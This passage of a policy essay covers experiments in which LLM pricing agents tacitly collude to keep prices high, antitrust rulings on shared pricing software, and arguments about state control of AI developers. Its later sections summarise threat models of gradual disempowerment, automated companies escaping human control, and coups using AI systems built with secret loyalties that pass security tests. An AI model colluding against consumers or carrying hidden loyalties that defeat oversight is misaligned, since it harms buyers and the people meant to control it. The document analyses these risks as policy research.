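The programs can learn to retaliate without being programmed to. While one seller charges the low price, the other earns $3 a day by keeping its price high and $6 by matching, so its program learns to match. The programs also have to learn to raise prices again, or their own random experiments would leave them stuck at low prices.

Calvano and colleagues measured collusion as the share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits that the sellers captured. Two sellers captured 70 to 90% of that gap, depending on the settings. In the main version, the share was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four. Early experiments with human players had rarely found tacit collusion among three sellers and almost never among four.

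To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its price in response, and both usually returned to the old prices within five to seven periods. The forced cut lost money in more than 95% of cases. When the programs gave little weight to future profits or could not remember past prices, most of the extra profit disappeared, so the high prices seem to have depended on the threat of retaliation.

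Other economists have suggested that such programs may charge high prices because they have not experimented enough to discover that undercutting is profitable. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that results depend on how a program learns. In reply, *Algorithmic Collusion* by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues argued that programs that experiment at random do learn real collusion.

A more practical objection was that the programs learned too slowly. At typical settings they took about 850,000 periods to settle down, which would be 97 years if they changed prices every hour. They began raising prices much earlier, but few businesses would put up with years of random experiments.

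### Language models learn faster

Large language models remove this obstacle because they are already trained. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents price competing products for 300 periods. Each agent received both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for its next turn. The agents were instructed to maximise long-run profit, and the instructions did not mention collusion. They could not communicate with each other and were not told that their competitor was a computer.

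Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. One set repeated that profit came first, and the other mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Both produced prices above the competitive level, but the first produced higher prices and near-monopoly profits. A business owner could easily choose between these wordings without realising that the choice mattered.

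Agents with the first instructions wrote more in their notes about avoiding price wars, which may help explain their pricing. To test whether this affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Over 3,024 trials, this raised prices by about 5% of a monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered them by a similar amount.

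Real competitors may use different systems, which could make tacit collusion harder. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents based on DeepSeek's R1 model. The agents had instructions to maximise profit over either a long period ("patient" agents) or a short one ("short-sighted" agents).

| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
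| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two patient, one with less data on rival prices | 7% |
| Two patient, one using a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences between sellers often weaken collusion, and suggest that governments encourage variety in pricing software. But a newer experiment, *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), casts doubt on whether buying from different AI developers provides enough variety. Lee ran markets of four sellers using the cheapest models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek, and tested 11 combinations of models, with 20 runs of 200 periods each.

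When all four sellers used the same model, Claude agents captured 79% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits, Gemini agents 72% and DeepSeek agents 24%. GPT agents captured none of it, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away. Mixing models did not reduce collusion on average, although markets with one seller using each model were less collusive than the average single-model market. Gemini agents tended to raise the price for everyone, but other agents charged slightly less and took more of the profit. An authority that punished whoever raised prices first could therefore miss the sellers that gained most.

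### Would it happen in a real market?

These are simulated markets in which a few sellers each offer one product and demand is steady. Results vary with the product and the software. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied markets for identical products, where the cheapest seller gets every customer. It tested seven standard learning programs in all 28 possible pairings, and 25 pairs ended at or near the competitive price. Language-model agents kept prices high when they saw the full history of both sellers' prices and chose a new price every period. Prices moved towards the competitive level when the agents worked from summaries of their own profits and revised prices only occasionally.

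Better software can also make collusion harder. Miklós-Thal and Tucker found that accurate forecasts of demand make undercutting more tempting when customers are willing to pay a lot.

However, Fish and colleagues found similar results with random shocks, unequal products and the newer GPT-5.2 model, and in auctions. They cite Dou, Goldstein and Ji, whose Q-learning programs sustained profits above the competitive level when trading securities.

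The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. Lee cites a study by Assad and colleagues, which found that where two stations competed locally, profit margins rose after both adopted pricing software but not when only one did. Another study found pricing patterns on Amazon consistent with tacit collusion. Neither study concerned language models, which have been used in pricing too recently to produce much public data. The experiments show that language models can collude, but not how common this will be. Markets with two or three sellers who can see each other's prices seem most at risk.

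### Two hotel cases

American courts have mostly considered an easier question, which is whether competitors break the law by getting price recommendations from the same software. Under the usual legal theory, this arrangement is like a wheel, with the software company as the hub and its customers as the spokes. A price-fixing conspiracy also requires a rim, meaning an agreement among the customers.

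In August 2025, in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, the federal appeals court for the western states ruled for hotels on the Las Vegas Strip. Guests had complained that the hotels all bought pricing software from Cendyn, which advertised that users accepted its recommendations 90% of the time. But the guests did not allege that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another, and on appeal they dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed among themselves. The court compared the software to a market research firm that several hotels hire. Each hotel would know more about its customers but would still have as much reason to undercut the others.

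The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* objected that the panel's ruling would exempt shared pricing software from antitrust scrutiny. That slightly overstates the ruling's reach. The court said its analysis might change if Cendyn, the software vendor, had shared confidential data, and it left open whether a company may give an outsider binding control of its prices. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026.

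Three months later, another appeals court, the Third Circuit, let a similar case against casino-hotels in Atlantic City go ahead. The software was from the same company, but in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026) the guests alleged that it combined the hotels' private prices and occupancy figures to recommend rates to each hotel. They also alleged that the hotels rented 5% fewer rooms in 2022 than in 2019 but charged 25% more for them, which would have raised room revenue by about 19%. Casino-hotels have a special reason to fill their rooms, because guests gamble. The court thought that keeping prices high while rooms stood empty made sense only if each hotel expected the others to do the same.

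When the Third Circuit reinstated guests' algorithmic price-fixing claims against casino-hotels, it used a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting head of the FTC. Under that test, if a man named Bob isn't allowed to collect confidential pricing information from every company in a market and then tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably isn't either. The guests still have to prove their allegations. *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels* (Goerlich, Powell and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the decision could lead to Supreme Court review.

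### Officials, states and Europe

The two decisions are compatible and have produced a fairly clear distinction. Holland & Knight (2026) sees a consensus emerging among courts that a claim can proceed if competitors gave private, sensitive data to a software company that pooled it to recommend prices. Without pooling, courts would dismiss a claim that the competitors had agreed with each other.

US antitrust agencies have argued for a somewhat broader rule, under which competitors can break the law by using a common algorithm for their starting prices, even if their final prices differ (Arnold & Porter, *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing*, 2025). On this view, a software company can invite competitors to act together, and they can accept by signing up.

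The Justice Department's largest case of this kind was against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. In a settlement announced in November 2025, RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' current private data to recommend rents. Nine states separately obtained $7 million from a national property manager, according to Mayer Brown. In May 2026 Daniel Glad, a senior criminal enforcer at the department, said that companies cannot make collusion legitimate by using software to do it.

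At least 12 states have brought cases or passed laws on algorithmic pricing, but some of these laws address problems other than collusion. Connecticut's, which took effect in October 2026, requires disclosure of surveillance pricing, in which a seller uses personal data to decide what to charge each customer. Disclosure may help a customer who would otherwise pay more than others, but not one who faces the same high price from every seller.

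European authorities do not need to prove a formal agreement. The European Commission's acting competition chief said in March 2026 that a "concerted practice" or an exchange of information was enough. This makes shared software easier to challenge. But a concerted practice still requires some coordination between companies, and European law allows each company to adapt to what it sees competitors doing. In guidance on consumer law, Britain's CMA has warned companies that they are fully responsible for what their AI agents do. That prevents a company from blaming its software supplier, but it does not make tacit collusion illegal.

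### What the line leaves out

None of the agents in Fish and colleagues' experiment pooled private data. Each saw only its own results and the sellers' prices, which customers can usually see too. Given where the courts have drawn the line, companies using such agents independently would probably win an antitrust case even if prices reached the monopoly level. A ban on pooling might therefore encourage companies to switch from shared software to separate AI agents that can collude without pooling data.

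*Protecting consumers from collusive prices due to AI* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) called for a change of policy to deal with collusion that programs learn without human involvement. One approach would be to regulate the pricing software. An authority could simulate a competitor's price cut and see whether a company's program retaliated. But matching a competitor's lower price is also ordinary competition, so the test would have to distinguish a response meant to win back customers from one that deters future cuts. It would also have to reproduce the company's actual instructions, data and competitors, since each can change the result.

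Telling an AI agent not to collude may not be enough. *Institutional AI* (2026) compared ways to restrain language-model agents that decided how much to produce. Lee reports that a written prohibition did not reduce collusion, but enforcement by an outside mechanism did. Authorities may do better to change the conditions that make collusion easy. They can already block mergers that would leave only two or three sellers. Keppo and colleagues suggest they also ask whether a merger would give competing systems the same pricing goals.

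### Automated companies that fix nothing

Competition law could reach some of what happens in Critch's production web, where automated companies gradually escape human control. The software in that story reads each company's cash flows and internal messages. If one supplier combined competitors' private data to advise them all on prices, it would be doing what the Atlantic City guests accuse Cendyn of. Authorities could also stop the automated companies from merging or agreeing to divide up customers.

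Dividing up customers without an agreement would be harder to stop. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language-model agents that sold several products learned to split the market without communicating. If automated companies arranged such a split by exchanging messages, a court could treat these as evidence of an agreement. If each company only reacted to what the other produced, the split would probably be as lawful as tacit collusion on price.

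The most harmful steps in the production web, such as companies no longer consulting their boards, involve no collusion. The companies do not fix prices or output, so there is no cartel to prosecute. Section 2 of the Sherman Act would apply only if one of them shut out its rivals. Europe's broader concept of a concerted practice would not cover these steps either, because the companies are not coordinating.

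Stopping collusion could even make this harm worse, because a cartel raises prices by producing less, and in Critch's story, production uses up what people need to survive. Breaking up the monopoly had the same effect in the earlier example of a product that harmed outsiders.

In Critch's story, the boards all want to keep more control but cannot strike a bargain to do it. The agents in the pricing experiments kept prices high without any bargain, because each responded to what the other did. Automated companies might conceivably sustain other kinds of restraint in the same way, a possibility Critch's story leaves out, and the gap in section 1 would protect them. However, a seller can see a competitor's price cut immediately, but it could not easily see that a competitor had stopped consulting its board. High prices also benefit the sellers themselves, and agents instructed to maximise profit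 would have no similar reason to hold back for the sake of people outside the market.

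## Does state control check private power or add to it?

Most remedies for AI's market failures, from splitting up a cloud company to a mandatory wait between model releases, need a government strong enough to make companies obey. Market safeguards require less state power. Customers who distrust one developer can move to another, and the fear of losing them gives developers a reason to behave. But this protects only customers, and only while they have good alternatives. A government can also act for people who never bought anything, such as patients at a hospital that criminals attack using an AI model. However, a company or citizen who distrusts the government cannot switch to another without leaving the country.

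A government that can stop a developer from releasing a model can also use that power to punish critics, reward allies or keep the best models for itself. The companies it supervises have a strong incentive to influence its decisions. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, predicts that any regulatory choke point "will inevitably become a tool of political power". Advocates of state control over AI companies therefore need to explain what would limit the government's use of that power.

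### Three older answers

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that regulators mostly serve the companies they regulate. "As a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry", which uses it to get subsidies, fix prices, hold back substitutes and keep out newcomers. Economists call this regulatory capture. Suppose a rule earns four companies an extra $100 million each and costs 200 million people $3 each. The public loses $200 million more than the companies gain, but each company will pay lobbyists to get the rule, and few people will spend an afternoon fighting it to save $3.

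Stigler's examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a new major airline since its creation in 1938. He also found that in the 1930s, American states tended to set stricter weight limits for trucks where trucks competed more directly with railways, and looser limits where farmers owned many trucks. So the biggest companies do not always win, and Stigler noted that small firms often have more influence in politics than in the market. In AI, Anthropic is the company most often suspected of seeking rules that limit competition. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) compares Amodei's testing proposals to letting brand-name drugmakers design the approval process for generics.

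John Kenneth Galbraith was more hopeful. In *American Capitalism* (1952), he argued that power on one side of a market tends to produce "countervailing power" on the other. Large retail chains forced manufacturers to cut their prices. Sears, for example, bought tyres from Goodyear for roughly a third less than the market price. Trade unions similarly bargained with large employers. Where the weaker side could not organise alone, Galbraith wanted the government to help, as it had by protecting unions and supporting farm prices. The equivalent in AI would be to help customers or workers bargain collectively with developers, which would leave the government with less to decide.

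Galbraith admitted that countervailing power fails when demand exceeds supply, because a seller with a queue of buyers can ignore any one of them. The companies that sell AI chips were in that position in 2026. Stigler objected that a powerful buyer and a powerful seller might split the gains. Bargaining also does nothing for people who are neither buyers nor sellers, such as the patients in the hospital example.

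The German ordoliberals wanted a state that was strong but did only a few things. The economist Walter Eucken and the lawyer Franz Böhm, who helped found the school in Freiburg in the 1930s, had seen courts in the Weimar Republic help cartels flourish by enforcing their contracts. Eucken argued in 1932 that a state that intervenes everywhere becomes weaker, because every interest group then has a reason to pressure it. In his *Principles of Economic Policy* (1952), he argued that the state should dissolve concentrations of economic power and set the rules of the economy without directing production. An independent monopoly office, bound only by law, would break up avoidable monopolies and make the rest charge what they would under competition.

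Böhm considered competition the best device ever invented for taking power away from people, and he distrusted concentrated public power as much as private. Neither he nor Eucken wanted to leave markets alone. Eucken insisted that owners be liable for the damage they cause, and he accepted limits on harms such as deforestation and factory waste.

By the ordoliberal standard, a published safety test that every developer must pass is a rule, while an official's choice of which companies may use a new model is direction. The distinction helps in judging what governments have done, but it assumes that law can bind a strong state. Two papers from 2025 give reasons to think AI could make such a state harder to bind.

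### Why states may need their citizens less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments serve their people partly because people vote, and perhaps even more because governments cannot function without them. Workers pay most of the taxes. Soldiers and police can refuse orders, and a government that mistreats the families they come from risks a revolt. Officials and judges use discretion when they apply the law. AI could replace people in all of these roles. The paper compares the result to "rentier states", which live on income from oil or similar sources and have less need to listen to their citizens.

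Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on workers and 20% from taxes on AI companies. If a tenth of the workers strike and stop paying tax, the government loses 8% of its revenue. If AI replaces so much labour that the two shares are reversed, the same strike costs it only 2%. But if the largest AI company pays half of the industry's tax, the government would lose 40% if that company left. The government would then have less to fear from its citizens and much more to fear from the company, so the conditions for the state to dominate its citizens and for the company to capture the state could arise together.

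Kulveit and colleagues expect economic, political and cultural influence to reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that profit on lobbying and on swaying public opinion, and looser rules then let them replace more workers. People also get more of their news, advice and companionship from AI systems, which may make it harder for them to organise against the change. As in Critch's production web, this can happen without anyone planning it, even if each AI system does exactly what its owner asks.

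This undermines the hope that one part of society can reliably correct another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, it could prevent poverty, but people would then depend on a government that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden", because the remedy for people's lost economic power relies more heavily on their political power, which is weakening too.

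Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar are worried about something more deliberate. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), they argue that AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They describe three ways this could happen:

- A head of government or military commander replaces officials and soldiers with AI systems that are loyal only to that leader.
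- The leaders of an AI project build secret loyalties into systems that pass security tests and later take part in a coup.
- A few people in a company or government have sole access to AI that is far better than humans at hacking, strategy or designing weapons.

Human coups need many people to cooperate. If a plot requires ten commanders, each with an independent 20% chance of refusing, the chance that all ten obey is about 11%. An army of identical AI systems might all obey or all refuse, so anyone who could control one could control them all.

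The first danger comes from governments, the second comes from companies, and the third could come from either. Nationalising the developers would therefore not remove the risk. Nationalisation might increase it, because a single state project would give a few officials exclusive access to the most capable AI.

### Are citizens really that easy to ignore?

Pensioners' political influence is evidence against the idea that such influence depends on usefulness. They do little paid work and cannot be drafted, yet politicians in most democracies court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in states that still need everyone else, including the people who run the elections and enforce the results.

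The evidence from oil is also mixed. Norway became rich from oil without becoming less democratic, and the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found in 2011 that over the long run, oil and minerals did not generally make countries more authoritarian. Others dispute that finding, and Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. The more important difference between oil and AI is that a government with oil money still needs soldiers, while AI could replace them.

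*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume AI will keep advancing without interruption. Mass unemployment might halt that advance, since people losing their jobs could still vote to restrict automation. Kulveit and colleagues accept that restrictions could help, but expect the countries that adopt them to fall behind those that don't. Their argument therefore depends heavily on competition between states, as Critch's does on competition between companies.

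The same technology could also make a coup harder. Soldiers can be bribed or frightened, but a military AI system might reliably refuse an unlawful order if its builders trained it to. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want governments and developers to require this. The requirement would work only if someone outside the chain of command could check the training, since the person giving the order might also control the system's design.

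Governments in 2026 still depend on millions of human taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Both papers examine what could happen as that dependence declines, though neither establishes how fast it will decline. Their arguments are a reason to settle who controls AI while voters, courts and civil servants can still force a decision.

### Washington takes control of releases

The US government's actions in the summer of 2026 are an early test. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which set up a voluntary scheme for models with advanced hacking abilities. Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom developers and officials would choose together. The National Security Agency would use a classified test to decide which models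 the scheme covered. The order said that nothing in this part authorised compulsory licensing.

Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were American, so it withdrew both models for everyone that evening. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) identifies this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

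The two sides disagreed about the danger. Sacks said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the demonstration had turned up only a few minor, previously known flaws, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also find. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

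On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the order four days later, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. The Atlantic Council notes that the two sides negotiated these terms in private, which gave other developers no guidance.

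OpenAI was next. It had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it began with about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved each company's participation. OpenAI put it more mildly, saying it had shared the list with the government, and added that such a process should not become the long-term default. The administration agreed to a general release on 8 July. Later that month, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a republished CNBC report, quoted unnamed sources saying that officials were now deciding who got new models. A White House official denied that the White House approved releases.

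In October, Conner (2026) called the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for Lawfare. Conner had already made the full case in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, arguing that no single step amounted to licensing but that together the steps did. The description seems fair. OpenAI may have been legally free to refuse the government's request, but it had just seen a competitor lose its two best products within hours. The system is still weaker than a real licensing system, because a developer willing to go to court might win.

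### Did the government check private power?

State control clearly did check private power in one sense. Anthropic said it had deployed the models to hundreds of millions of people, and one letter from the Commerce Department was enough to make it withdraw them, so companies like this are not yet beyond a government's control. But the government was controlling who could use finished models. Chatham House points out that restrictions just before release do not slow the development of better models. Such restrictions would therefore do little about the race Amodei described in September.

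It is harder to show that the government meant to favour particular companies. It was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, which had tried to limit how the military used its models. The Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. When the order was issued, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. But two weeks later it restricted OpenAI's next model, which Axios took as a sign that Anthropic was no longer being singled out.

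Amazon's role is also ambiguous. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that concerns raised by Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, led to the order. Amazon is Anthropic's competitor, but also its shareholder and supplier, so it stood to both gain and lose from the shutdown.

The scheme gave large companies an advantage, whether or not anyone intended it. The first users of GPT-5.6 had nearly two weeks to build products with it, or to repair their software, before their competitors could start. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that control over "trusted partner" status strengthens both the White House and the leading developers, while smaller companies struggle to catch up. The government also consulted developers on the detailed framework it completed in August. *A secret AI review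 framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government largely left out open-source developers when it previewed the rules.

Stigler's theory of regulatory capture explains only part of this. It predicts rules that protect established companies, and secret rules that only those companies have read come close to that. But Anthropic, which had lobbied harder than most for a government power to block models, was the first company to suffer from one. Patronage describes this better than capture does. In a patronage system, a company's treatment depends on its current relations with the people in power, so even a large company can suddenly lose its privileges. This gives every developer a reason to please the government in matters unrelated to safety.

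The most serious weakness was the lack of review. Commerce's letter did not explain the danger. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, says the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries but applied to nearly all foreigners. The essay also questions whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, because the user never receives the model. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the order a week later. The motive is also disputed. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that some people blamed the order on Anthropic's sharing a powerful model with a South Korean telecommunications company, and others on the quarrel with the Pentagon.

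The executive order offers little protection either. It creates no rights that a developer could enforce in court, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini thinks developers would have limited ability to challenge a decision that their model is covered. The government has not published the August framework. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the campaign group Protect Democracy sued for it and received 132 pages of records, which revealed the framework only "very partly". The Center for American Progress warns that officials could secretly give one political party early access to a new model before an election and refuse it to the other. There is no sign that anyone has done this, but the public might never find out if the rules are secret.

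### Dividing the authority

A government may need to withdraw a dangerous model within hours, and no court or legislature can decide that quickly. But others can set the standard in advance and check the decision afterwards. Several designs would divide these tasks, and each protects against a different abuse.

| Design | What it guards against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent agency** | Leaders who use safety powers for favours or revenge | The industry may capture it |
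| **Courts** | Orders without a legal or factual basis | Judges may be slow or defer to secret evidence |
| **Published criteria** | Different treatment of similar models | Developers may adapt models to stay under the line |
| **Several licensed developers** | One group having sole control of the best AI | They may race each other |
| **Outside auditors** | Companies that hide dangers and officials who exaggerate them | They may depend on whoever hires them |

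The US Commerce Department already has a centre for testing AI models, but it has been losing independence. *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press report carried by América TeVé, says the centre's officials were asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It dismissed one director within days and lost the next after a few months, and it has stopped publishing its reports on some models. Some people think being closer to the president could bring it more money and attention.

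Legal independence would protect such a centre from the president but not from the industry. The airline regulator Stigler described was also an independent agency. An agency also needs enough money and expertise to run its own tests, or it will have to rely on the developers to tell it what their models can do.

Published criteria would have helped in June, because the government could have tested Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 against the same standard and shown whether Anthropic's model was more dangerous. It could keep the test questions secret, so that developers can't train their models to pass them, as long as it publishes the kinds of ability that trigger a restriction and what happens next. An article in Tech Policy Press warns against relying on computing power alone as the trigger, because developers can stay below a limit or greatly improve a model with cheap training afterwards. It suggests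 adding tests for dangerous abilities and letting officials update the criteria.

Prompt court review would limit the cost of mistakes without delaying urgent action. Suppose a suspended model is worth $50 million a day to its users. A mistaken order would cost them $950 million if it lasted 19 days, but $250 million if a judge overturned it after five. If the order was justified, the judge would keep it in force.

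American courts have required something like this for censorship. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a state film board that wanted to ban a film had to go to court quickly and prove its case there. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) calls for similar protections in any licensing system for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, even though courts have not settled whether weights count as speech. The Center for American Progress would let Congress override an order, in addition to court review. The hearings and time limits in the FRONTIER Act would be a more modest check.

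Licensing several developers would prevent any one of them, or any official who controlled it, from having the only access to the most capable AI. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that no one could control all of those systems through a secret loyalty in one company's models. However, having several developers also makes the race faster. In Gan's model, adding a third lab made a catastrophe more likely, but a common rule reduced the risk by more than the third lab increased it. Having several developers is therefore much safer if the same limits on pace apply to all of them.

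Outside auditors would give judges and the public evidence that came from neither the company nor the government. In his June testing proposal, Amodei relied on such evidence and asked for protection against political favouritism. To guard against coups, auditors would also need to check models for secret loyalties, which is harder than testing whether a model can hack. Assigning auditors at random, as Anthropic's framework suggests, would make them more trustworthy, as long as the developer could not dismiss them for an unwelcome result.

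All of these designs concern the power to restrict developers, so they would do little to stop a president from replacing civil servants or soldiers with obedient AI systems. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes that the legislature approve major government uses of AI, much as the US Senate confirms senior officials. Legislators could ask how a system would respond to an unlawful order, which is hard to settle in a statute. They would also have to make sure that nobody changed the system after approval.

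Dividing authority protects better against a coup than against gradual disempowerment. A coup becomes harder if its leader has to win over an agency, a court and several developers. But if the agency, the court and the auditors all hand their work to AI because it is cheaper and faster, they may remain separate in law while people lose influence over all of them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and measuring how many decisions AI already makes. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, since each country would be under pressure to relax them if others did not have them.
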